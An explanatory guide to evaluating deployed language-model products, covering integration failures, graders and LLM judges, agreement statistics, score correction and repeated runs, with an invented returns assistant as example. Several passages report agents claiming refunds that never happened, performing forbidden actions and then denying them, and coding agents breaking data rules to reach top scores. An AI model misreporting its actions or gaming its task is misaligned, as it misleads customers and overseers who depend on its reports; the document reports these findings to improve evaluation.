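# Evaluation methods for deployed language model products

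## The product under test and the ways it fails

A language model product is software that uses a language model to do a job for its users, such as answering questions about a company's policy or changing a booking. Besides the model, it includes a prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives with every request. Many products add retrieval, which searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds, and tools, which let the model look up records or act in other systems. The product also has settings, such as the model version and the maximum reply length; a parser that turns the model's text into data for other programs; and an interface where people type and read. Evaluating the product means running all of these parts together on known inputs and measuring how well the product does its job.

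Evaluating a product is different from evaluating the model it uses. Model developers publish benchmark scores, which compare models on shared sets of questions. *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar that grew out of their courses, contrasts these scores with product evaluations, which also cover the prompts, retrieval, tools and application code. Its example is an agent, a model that works in steps and calls tools, used to cancel orders. The product team needs to know whether the agent picks the right order and whether it waits for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer. A high score on graduate-level science questions gives the team little information about either.

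### The returns assistant

An invented product will serve as the running example. It is fictional, and so are all its numbers.

An online shop runs a returns assistant. A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The assistant's code searches the shop's returns policy for the passages closest to the message, then fetches the order record, with the price and the delivery date. The model receives the prompt, the passages, the record and the message. It writes a reply that cites the passages it relied on, followed by a short block of JSON, a plain-text format for structured data:

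`{"action": "refund", "amount": 40.00, "confidence": 0.95}`

The parser reads this block and sends the action to the shop's payment system, while the customer sees only the reply. The confidence figure is the model's own estimate of how likely the action is to be right. The shop tests the assistant on 200 prepared cases, and the current release passes 180 of them, or 90%. The developers now have a candidate release with a new model and a shorter prompt, and must decide whether to ship it.

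Any part of this product can fail even if the model hasn't changed. Someone shortening the prompt may delete the line about sale items. Retrieval may return the rules for furniture when the customer bought a kettle. The order lookup may time out and give the model an empty record, or a length limit may cut off the JSON before its closing bracket. The parser may reject a sensible amount because it starts with a currency sign. The interface may drop the citations, so the customer can't check the answer.

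*Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines an integration failure as one where each component works well on its own but the combination does not. The study examined the May 2024 versions of 100 open-source applications that combined a language model with document retrieval. Of these, 77 had more than three types of integration defect. Retrieval was imprecise in 45, and in 26 the model's output came in a format that the rest of the software could not use. The applications are old by now, and the count includes missing safeguards, such as having no check on the format of the input. The figures are therefore a much better guide to how many ways the applications could fail than to how often users encountered a failure.

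Developers' own bug reports suggest the same thing. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,268 posts and code snippets about faulty agents into eleven types of bug. One type, the "model bug", covers asking a model for something it cannot do. Other types include prompts with missing pieces, wrong settings, and output that the parser cannot read.

### How much the surroundings matter

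*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement of how a harness, the code that controls what a model sees and can do, affects performance. Huyut ran four models with downloadable weights through 156 customer cases at a simulated bank, testing each model in five harnesses. One harness put the bank's whole manual in the prompt, another let the model reach the manual only through search, and a third had a second copy of the model review every action before it went through. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly with the reviewer and 82.1% with search, while another stayed between 87.8% and 89.7% across all five harnesses. The test of whether harness effects differ between models fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), so some of that contrast may be due to chance.

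The returns assistant also depends on finding the right piece of policy. The models broke the bank's rules in 17.1% of cases when the search found no relevant section of the manual, compared with 10.3% when it found one. They also made mistakes in every harness on rules that needed date arithmetic, so a shop with a 30-day return window would do well to count the days in ordinary code.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested finished products by sending identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their chat websites and through the API, which programmers use to call a model directly. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on average through the websites, and the answers were slightly less repeatable. The ranking of models could also change. On one reasoning test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude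 Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but scored just below it on the website. Providers do not disclose which version of a model answers on each channel, so part of the gap may come from differences between model versions.

The model still matters. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a comparison across many benchmarks, the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), no harness led consistently, and the direction of the effect changed with the model. Averages like these help someone choose a model, but they don't show a team about to ship whether its harness helps or hurts its particular model.

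*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews the research on agents that write software and concludes that gains at one layer often fail to reach the final result. By the same logic, the shop could improve its assistant's policy search without changing the number of correct refunds. It has to test the whole assistant to find out whether that number changed.

### Tasks, trials and outcomes

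Teams use different terms for such tests. The definitions here largely follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A *task* is one test case, with a defined input and a criterion for success. A *trial* is one attempt by the product at one task, so running a task five times gives five trials. A *suite* is a fixed set of tasks that run together. The *grader* decides whether a trial passed. It can be code, a person or another language model, and it makes mistakes too. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including tool calls and intermediate results. The *outcome* is the state of the world, or of a test copy of it, after the trial.

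The cracked kettle is one task in the returns assistant's suite. Its input is the customer's message, the order record and the policy. Its criterion is that the test copy of the payments database ends up with exactly one refund of €40 for that order.

Suppose the transcript of one trial ends with "Your refund is booked", but in the underlying JSON the model has written the amount as "40 euros". The payment system accepts only numbers, so it rejects the request, and the shop's code logs the error and carries on. The customer gets no refund, so the trial should fail. A grader that queries the database will catch this, but one that reads only the reply will pass the trial.

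Mismatches of this kind are common among failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 recorded runs of agents on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that checks the actual state of the system after each run. Among failed runs, 45% in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks ended with the agent claiming that something had happened when it had not, such as a refund or a return request. Most runs succeeded, so these false claims occurred in about 6% of all runs, telecom tasks included. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported, and 10.3% of those reports involved an agent misreporting its own actions. People who post about failures are not a random sample, so that figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

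The opposite mismatch also occurs. In 26% of the rule violations in the simulated bank, the agent carried out a forbidden action and then told the customer it had not. Huyut saw this most often when the model wrote its actions and its message in a single reply, as the returns assistant does. In those cases, the scripted customer asked for an exception as if the agent had already refused, which may have prompted the denial. Even so, anyone reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

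For tasks that are supposed to change something, such as issuing a refund, the grader should check whether the change happened. If the refund is missing, developers can read the transcript to find out why.

### Seven kinds of failure

A 90% pass rate on 200 tasks doesn't show whether the assistant fails the same 20 tasks on every run or a different 20 each time, or whether it is hesitant or completely sure when it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They asked whether a system behaves the same way twice, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. They tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two benchmarks and found that reliability in this sense had improved far less than accuracy.

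Their questions apply to the returns assistant, but a product's components, output format and source documents can cause additional failures. It helps to sort the failures by the kind of test that would expose them.

The product can give different results for the same input. For example, a customer asks to return shoes worn once outdoors, and the assistant approves the refund. Given the same message and order record a second time, it refuses. Evaluators test for this with repeated runs, in which the product does the same task many times.

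The assistant may also fail when a customer words the same request differently. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". The shop's assistant might similarly handle "I'd like to return this" but fail on "this is going back". Input perturbation tests for this sensitivity by changing the input in a way whose correct effect on the output is known in advance.

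Some components do nothing useful or do harm. For example, a long paragraph on gift returns in the current prompt may lead the model to refuse ordinary returns, in which case the shorter prompt is an improvement. A team can test this by ablation, which means removing one component and rerunning the same evaluation. This is especially important for the candidate release, which changes both the model and the prompt, because a single new score cannot separate their effects.

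The amount "40 euros", which caused the customer to lose a refund, is malformed output. Schema parsing catches this kind of error by checking each output against the declared fields, types and permitted values. It would not catch a refund of 400.00 for a €40 kettle, because 400.00 is a valid number.

The assistant can also make unsupported claims. For example, it might tell a customer that the return period is 60 days and cite a passage that gives 30. Grounding checks compare the answer's claims with the source material the product was given. If the policy page is out of date, an answer can pass this check and still be wrong.

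Misplaced confidence causes harm when a later step relies on it. Suppose the shop pays refunds automatically whenever the stated confidence is 0.95 or higher, but only 70 of every 100 such refunds are correct. The threshold then offers much less protection than it seems to. The shop could discover this by measuring calibration, which means comparing stated confidence with the share of answers that are right.

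The seventh kind of failure, change after release, does not show up in the suite's score. After Christmas, people start writing in about presents that someone else bought, which none of the 200 tasks covers. The product still scores 90% on the suite while customers get bad answers. Monitoring in use is the method for detecting such changes.

These kinds of failure overlap. The "40 euros" may turn up in one trial out of ten, making it both an unstable result and a malformed output. The kinds also leave out severity, the last of the four questions, so a clumsy reply and a refund to the wrong person each count as one failed task. Rabanser and colleagues checked simulated customer-service conversations for broken rules and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. A shop will want to count those separately.

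### Before release and after it

Developers can run the first six methods before any customer sees the new version. They know the inputs and the right results, can repeat a trial as often as they like, and can test the current release and the candidate on identical tasks. This lets them find regressions, which are things that worked in the previous release and no longer do. *AI Evals* recommends small, purpose-built suites for this, often of 100 or more examples covering core features, past bugs and known edge cases, and cheap enough to run at every change. The test version also has to behave like the one customers get. If the shop runs its suite with the full policy pasted into the prompt but the live product uses search, the 90% doesn't measure the live product's performance.

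Observation after release uses real messages, including ones that nobody thought to write a task for. However, customers encounter problems before the developers do, and a live message usually comes without a known right answer to grade against. A team can grade a sample of conversations afterwards and watch for indirect signs of problems, such as complaints or requests for a human.

Some checks can run both before and after release. The shop can run its schema check on the test suite and on every live reply, where it can stop a malformed refund from reaching the payment system. Husain and Shankar call such a live check a guardrail and distinguish it from evaluators, which usually run after the customer has the answer. They also advise turning failures found in monitoring into new test cases. For the shop, that would mean adding cases about Christmas presents to the suite before the next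 release.

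## Graders and how often they are wrong

The returns assistant's 90% pass rate is based on a grader's verdicts, some of which may be wrong. A grader can reject a good output or accept a bad one (a false pass). Developers often discover wrong rejections because they look into failures. They have less reason to reread trials that passed, so false passes are easier to miss.

### Code, people and models as graders

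A code grader can check anything a program can look up or compute, such as whether the test database holds exactly one refund of €40. It costs little to run and gives repeatable results. *AI Evals* recommends using code wherever it can check the condition directly, because such checks need no human labels. Code graders make errors when their rules don't match the task. Anthropic describes benchmark tasks from the research organisation METR where the instructions were to reach a certain score but the grader required a higher one, so agents that followed the instructions failed.

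People can decide questions that call for judgment, such as whether a reply would make sense to an upset customer, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. *AI Evals* advises most teams to let one domain expert settle what counts as good. This avoids disputes, but the team never learns how often a second expert would have decided differently.

A judge, meaning a language model used as a grader, can answer many of the same questions as human graders at far lower cost. It may be too lenient or too strict, its verdicts may depend on things unrelated to quality, and they may change when it is asked again. A team can't tell how much these problems matter until it compares the judge's verdicts with those of people.

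### A code grader that was too strict

In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent gets the code behind a published scientific paper and must answer questions that require running it. Sayash Kapoor (2025) reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. Running the model in Claude Code, a less constrained harness, raised the score to 78%, and correcting the tasks and the grading raised it to 95%.

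The benchmark's builders ran each task three times by hand and accepted answers that fell within a statistical range around their results. When all three runs gave the same number, the grader accepted only that number and rejected rounded answers. In Anthropic's example, it expected 96.124991… and rejected "96.12". Other tasks were worded so loosely that an answer based on a reasonable reading could be marked wrong. The team accepted the model's answers on eight tasks after checking them by hand, and dropped a ninth because its dataset was no longer online.

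These faults had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was built, and most failures were real. As a product improves, grading errors can make up a growing share of the remaining failures. The shop should therefore read the transcripts of its 20 failed tasks before it changes the assistant. It should also read some of the passes, since reviewing failures alone can only raise the score. Kapoor mentions that another benchmark, TauBench, counted empty responses as successes.

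### Validating a judge

Suppose the shop wants to know whether each reply tells the customer every step for returning an item. The wording varies too much for a simple rule to check this, so the shop builds a judge.

Setting up a judge starts with writing a criterion that gives two people the same things to look for, such as "Pass if the reply names every step the policy requires of the customer, and the deadline." A criterion like "The reply is helpful" leaves the standard to each reader. *AI Evals* recommends a separate judge for each type of failure and a plain pass or fail, because people use the middle of a five-point scale inconsistently. It also recommends reading real outputs before settling the criterion, since reviewers revise their idea of a good answer as they read. Anthropic suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

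Next, someone who knows the policy labels 100 to 200 replies, which should include plenty of failures. In Jarmak's example, a product has 20 clear defects in every 1,000 outputs. A random sample of 100 would contain about two, and a judge that missed one of them would appear to miss half of all defects. If one reply in ten is bad, the shop's expert would have to read about 600 random replies to find 60 bad ones, so searching for likely failures makes sense. The resulting sample can be used to measure how the judge treats good and bad replies, but not how often the product fails.

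The shop then splits the labels. *AI Evals* suggests putting 10 to 20% in the judge's prompt as examples, using 40 to 45% for development, and holding back the rest for a final test. The development and test sets should each have 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures, where possible. Jarmak adds that related cases belong in the same set. Otherwise the judge may see a reworded version of a test case during development.

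On the development set, the shop measures two rates:

- the pass rate on good outputs, which is the share of good replies that the judge passes;
- the false-pass rate, which is the share of bad replies that the judge passes.

Published work uses conflicting names for the measures of a judge's accuracy. In *AI Evals*, the "true positive rate" is the share of failures that the judge catches, while in much of the statistical literature on judges it is the share of good answers that the judge accepts. Anyone comparing figures has to check whether "positive" means a failure or a good answer.

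The shop reads the cases where the judge and the expert disagree. They may disagree because the prompt is vague, the judge doesn't have the order record, or the expert made a mistake. After fixing these problems, the shop measures the judge again. Each round fits the judge more closely to the development set, so the final figures have to come from the unseen test set. If they are much worse than the development figures, the shop needs to revise the judge and collect a fresh test set. Jarmak recommends repeating the validation whenever the judge's model, the criterion or the format of the replies changes.

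### Why raw agreement misleads

It is tempting to report a single number, the share of cases on which judge and expert agree. Jarmak works through an example with 100 cases:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 85 | 5 |
| Expert fails | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 cases. But each passes 90 of the 100, so two people handing out passes at that rate without reading anything would agree on about 82: 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases by both passing, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% by both failing. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two achieved:

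κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

This judge passes 85 of 90 good replies (94%) and 5 of 10 bad ones (50%), so it agrees with the expert on 90 of the 100 cases. A judge that passed every reply would also agree on 90, but its kappa would be 0.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured both agreement and kappa for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, where judges choose the better of two answers, they agreed with people 79 to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. With three equally common labels, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to the agreement figure leaving out cases that people called a tie.

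The study's results on JudgeBench are easier to interpret because the benchmark's answers are objectively right or wrong. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama 3.3 70B, fifth best on MT-Bench, came close to last. A judge's record on one kind of question is weak evidence of how it will do on another, so the shop has to validate its judge on its own replies.

### Correcting the pass rate

Once the two rates are known, they can be used to correct the product's score. The judge's passes consist of good replies that it rightly passed and bad replies that it wrongly passed:

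observed = true rate × pass rate on good + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed − false-pass rate) / (pass rate on good − false-pass rate)

Suppose the shop's judge passes 184 of 200 replies, or 92%. In validation it passed 98% of good replies and 40% of bad ones. The corrected pass rate is (0.92 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.52 / 0.58, or about 89.7%.

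The correction is only 2.3 points because most replies are good, so there are few bad ones for the judge to pass by mistake. It would still pass four of every ten bad replies, a serious weakness if the shop relies on it to catch them.

The 98% and the 40% are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the variance of the corrected rate. With p for the observed rate, t for the corrected rate, g for the pass rate on good outputs and f for the false-pass rate, it is approximately:

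[ p(1 − p)/n + t² × g(1 − g)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (g − f)²

Here n is the number of judged replies, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of replies labeled good and bad. If the shop's rates came from 50 good and 50 bad replies, the paper's small-sample interval runs from about 80% to 100%. A single labeled reply can visibly change the corrected rate, which would have been 86.7% if the judge had passed all 50 good replies instead of 49.

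With so few labels, the shop might do better without the judge. If its expert graded 100 randomly chosen replies and found about 90% of them good, the margin of error would be roughly 6 points either way. Lee and colleagues tested their correction on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of model answers. It reduced the bias for all six models they studied, and the 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, and for all seven judges, using the same number of human labels directly would have given a less variable estimate. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, using a judge did better than using the human labels alone.

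### Comparing two releases

A judge is more economical if the shop can label once and reuse the judge's two error rates for every release, but this works only if those rates are the same for each release. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where they weren't. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, and the confidence interval for the difference (Gemma minus Qwen) was entirely below zero.

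The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's pass rates for the two differed by only 9 points, compared with 38 for Qwen's answers. The formula divides by this difference, so a small difference magnifies any mismatch. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them, correctly showed which model was ahead but estimated the lead at about 15 points, which was too high.

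The same thing could happen to the shop on a smaller scale. Suppose the candidate release writes more polished replies, and the judge passes 55% of its bad ones instead of 40%. If both releases score 92%, the candidate's corrected rate is (0.92 − 0.55) / (0.98 − 0.55), or about 86%, against 89.7% for the current release. The two would look identical if the shop applied the same error rates to both, so it should label some replies from each release to estimate the judge's error rates separately.

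### Known biases

Position bias is a judge's preference for the first or second answer when it compares two. Swapping the order of the answers exposes it. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's choices departed from an even split between the two positions. The departure was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 points for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B.

Evidence is mixed on whether judges favor longer answers. In the same study, the length difference between two answers had almost no correlation with the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs with deliberately padded or shortened answers and found that most judges favored the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored the shorter one. These pairs test the effect of length more directly, because in ordinary pairs a longer answer may also contain more useful information.

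Judges may also favor their own output, as *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found for models that handle images as well as text. *AI Evals* says the same model can usually serve as both product and judge, provided that the judge matches human labels on a narrow question. That seems reasonable for a single release. If a new release switches the product to the judge's model, the shop should measure the judge's error rates again.

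For a judge that grades one reply at a time, severity may matter most. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. All 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores, but the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on average. All five model version changes in the study shifted the scores, by up to 133 points. A company that upgraded its judge and its assistant together could mistake a stricter judge for a worse assistant. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts.

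### Repeatability and voting

Judges can also give different verdicts on the same answers from one run to the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair disagreed with its own majority verdict. The pairs were close in quality by design, and Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers, so some of the disagreement may reflect position bias. It took a majority vote of 11 trials to match the 50-trial result 95% of the time.

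Much of this variation comes from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the standard deviation of a judge's repeated scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0 and 1.01 at temperature 1. Even modest variation can matter when products have similar scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, the uncertainty from rerunning the judge was about as large as the gap between neighboring models.

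In *From weeks to a day*, an account of Airbnb's evaluation system, Saberidokht reports that the judge drifted by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the improvements Airbnb's engineers were looking for were often only 1 to 3%. The engineers stored each verdict and reused it whenever the same output came up again. This removed a lot of noise, because more than half of the outputs from competing versions were identical. Saberidokht argues that a majority vote over several runs, the obvious alternative, converges on the judge's usual verdict, which is not necessarily the correct one.

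Taking a majority vote over repeated calls to a judge favors the verdict it gives most often on a reply, so voting helps only where that verdict is right. The shop's judge passes 40% of bad replies. If each bad reply has an independent 40% chance of passing on every call, a majority of 11 votes lowers the false-pass rate to about 25%. If the judge always passes the same 40% of bad replies, the rate stays at 40%. If a particular bad reply has a 60% chance of passing on each call, 11 votes raise that chance to about 75%.

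Much of the judges' error seems to persist across repeated calls. Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the strongest position bias in Norman and colleagues' study, was also the most repeatable, scoring 0.99 out of 1. Sunkavalli found that one or two calls per essay gave a stable score. On three of four sets of English essays, though, the judges were still less accurate than a second trained human, even when repeated calls were averaged. Using 30 to 100 human-scored essays to correct the judges removed most of the correctable error.

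Storing verdicts makes two releases easier to compare, but like voting, it doesn't correct the grader's mistakes, because reusing a wrong verdict repeats the mistake. The shop still needs human labels to find out whether the verdicts are right.

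## Repeated runs

Even with a perfect grader, the returns assistant would not score exactly 90% every time, because the same request can get different replies. To measure this run-to-run variance, a team runs the suite several times with the same settings and records the result of every trial. Each *run* is one trial of every task, so the results give a pass rate for each task as well as an average for the whole suite.

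### Why identical requests give different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature 0 the software instead takes the most probable token, so the same request should always produce the same reply, but in practice the replies often differ.

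The cause is rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order changes between requests. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can't see or control. Many people instead blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will normally repeat its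 calculations exactly.

These rounding differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. At temperature 0, the engineers asked a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers changed the code so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were the same. The fix made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

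The type and number of processors can also change a reply at temperature 0, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones nearly removed the differences. A company that calls a model through a provider's API usually can't choose the processors or the numerical precision.

Tools also add variation. The assistant's order lookup may time out in one trial and work in the next. The date can also change the result, because an order that is 30 days old today will be outside the return window tomorrow unless the test uses a fixed date.

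Small differences between an agent's runs can grow, because each step depends on everything before it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two trials in which the same model, at temperature 0, had to add a method to Django, a web programming framework. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one trial continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In one trial, the model's first search covered a single file, and it put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, its first search covered a whole directory, and it found the right place and passed.

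### pass@k and pass^k

Two products with the same 90% average pass rate can differ in how consistently they pass repeated runs. If every task has a 0.9 probability of passing on each run, a randomly chosen task has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of passing five times in a row. If nine tasks in ten always pass and the rest always fail, that chance is 90%.

Two measures capture this difference. The chance that at least one of k trials succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k. To estimate them, a team runs each task m times, where m is at least k, and counts its successes, c. Bjarnason and colleagues give these formulas:

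pass@k = average over tasks of [ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) ]

pass^k = average over tasks of [ C(c, k) / C(m, k) ]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Suppose a task passes four of five trials and k is 3. There are ten ways to pick three trials. Four of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 0.4. All ten include at least one success, so pass@3 is 1.

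Raising a task's observed pass rate to the power k, as *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) does, overestimates pass^k on average. Here that method gives 0.8³, or 0.51. If a task passes half the time, the true chance of five successes in a row is about 3%, but estimating it this way from five trials gives 11% on average.

The returns assistant lies between the two imaginary products. Suppose 164 of its 200 tasks always pass, 4 always fail and 32 pass half the time. It then averages 180 passes per run, or 90%. All five trials succeed on about 165 tasks, so pass^5 is 82.5%, and at least one succeeds on about 195, so pass@5 is 97.5%.

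Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers rely on every time. The shop needs pass^k because a correct answer on another try doesn't help a customer who was wrongly refused a refund. The two measures can give very different results. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested one agent three times on planning and scheduling problems. On the 34 hard tasks, it succeeded at least once on 11 but all three times on only one.

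pass@k is also useful only if something can pick out the successful attempt. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave coding agents the job of improving a program that predicts flight delays. Keeping the best of three attempts, as scored on a separate set of flights, reliably gave a better program than a single attempt. But in 10 of 312 attempts the agent broke the rules on using data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A team that simply kept the best score would often have kept a rule-breaking program.

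### How many runs a comparison needs

Researchers often publish an agent's score from a single run. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much such a score depends on luck. They tested 12 configurations, combining three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each one ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 real software issues, for 60,000 trials in all. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation of the run scores was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

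Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any of the six pairs of model and harness, and one model's score dropped from 31.4% to 20.4%. Jarmak notes more generally that if customers get a product at a higher temperature, testing it at 0 measures a different system.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs can easily differ by 2 points even if nothing has changed. Calculating how many runs are needed to detect a real gap takes four steps.

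1. If run scores have standard deviation σ, the average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.
2. The difference between two agents' averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), because both averages contribute error.
3. By the usual 5% rule, a team counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured gap would fall short half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger.
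4. The true gap Δ must therefore be at least 2.80 × σ√(2/n), which rearranges to n ≥ 2 × (2.80σ/Δ)².

For σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2 points, this gives 2 × 2.1² = 8.8, so each agent needs 9 runs. Halving the gap to 1 point quadruples the result to 35.3, or 36 runs. At σ = 1.8, the largest value in the study, a 2-point gap takes 13 runs. The calculation treats σ as known, but a team has to estimate it. The three models in the study are old, so a team should measure σ on its own product.

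Averaging over 500 tasks keeps the standard deviation small. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had only one task, which they repeated 52 times for each of six pairings of agent and model. Attempts by the same pairing typically varied more than the six pairings' averages did. When they compared two pairings using three attempts from each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 attempts per agent.

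### What repetition can't narrow

Another large study seems to suggest that repeated runs are hardly worth doing. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems, with two prompts. They concluded that even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval around a model's score by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model.

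Their argument splits the uncertainty in two. Each task has its own probability of passing. The between-task variance, B, measures how much these probabilities differ from task to task. The within-task variance, W, measures how much the result of a single task varies from trial to trial. For a task that passes with probability p it is p(1 − p), and W is the average over all tasks. With N tasks and R runs, the variance of the score is:

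(B + W/R) / N

More runs shrink only the W/R part. Going from one run to infinitely many reduces the variance by a factor of (B + W)/B, or 1 + W/B. In the study this factor ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. The width of an interval depends on the square root of the variance, so extra runs could narrow an interval by at most 1 − 1/√1.71, or about 23%. Extra runs helped so little because about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs.

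Both studies are right, because they estimate different things. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate how an agent would score on the same 500 tasks if they ran it again. Because the tasks are fixed, B doesn't contribute to the variance, and the remaining term, W/(RN), shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate. Zhou and colleagues estimate how a model would do on new problems of the same kind. Their 99 problems may happen to be easier or harder than others, and running them again can't show whether they are.

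For the returns assistant, N is 200, B is 0.05 and W is 0.04. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| What the shop wants to know | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on new tasks of the same kind | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Pass rate on these 200 tasks | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Five runs cut the uncertainty about this suite by more than half but leave most of the uncertainty about new customers. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design tasks, calculates intervals for both kinds of uncertainty from three runs of a Claude agent. It notes that neither kind of interval predicts the result of a single new run, which would add its own variation.

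The products also differed in how much their results varied between runs. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, scores averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. That implies W was about half of the total variance, so repetition could have narrowed an interval for new tasks by almost 30%. In *AgentLens* (2026), half of the 32 coding scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others, although the researchers had deliberately chosen a model that would show such variation. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3 and problems that a model could answer in one reply, and caution that their limit may not hold elsewhere.

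A team can estimate both variances from two or three runs. It computes R/(R − 1) × p(1 − p) for each task, where p is the task's observed pass rate, and averages the results to get W. It then subtracts W/R from the variance of the observed pass rates to get B.

The shop can then decide whether to spend money on more runs or more tasks. For estimating performance on new tasks, Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs as √(W/B × cost of a new task / cost of a run). The shop's W/B is 0.8, so if writing and checking a new task costs as much as 20 runs, the best number is √16, or 4 runs.

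### Counting trials as if they were tasks

Five runs of 200 tasks produce 1,000 trials, but the trials are not independent because each task is repeated. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 points. According to the table above, that is too small for new tasks (1.7) and too large for the fixed suite (0.6). Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where intervals from pooled trials were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models in their ranking were too close to separate.

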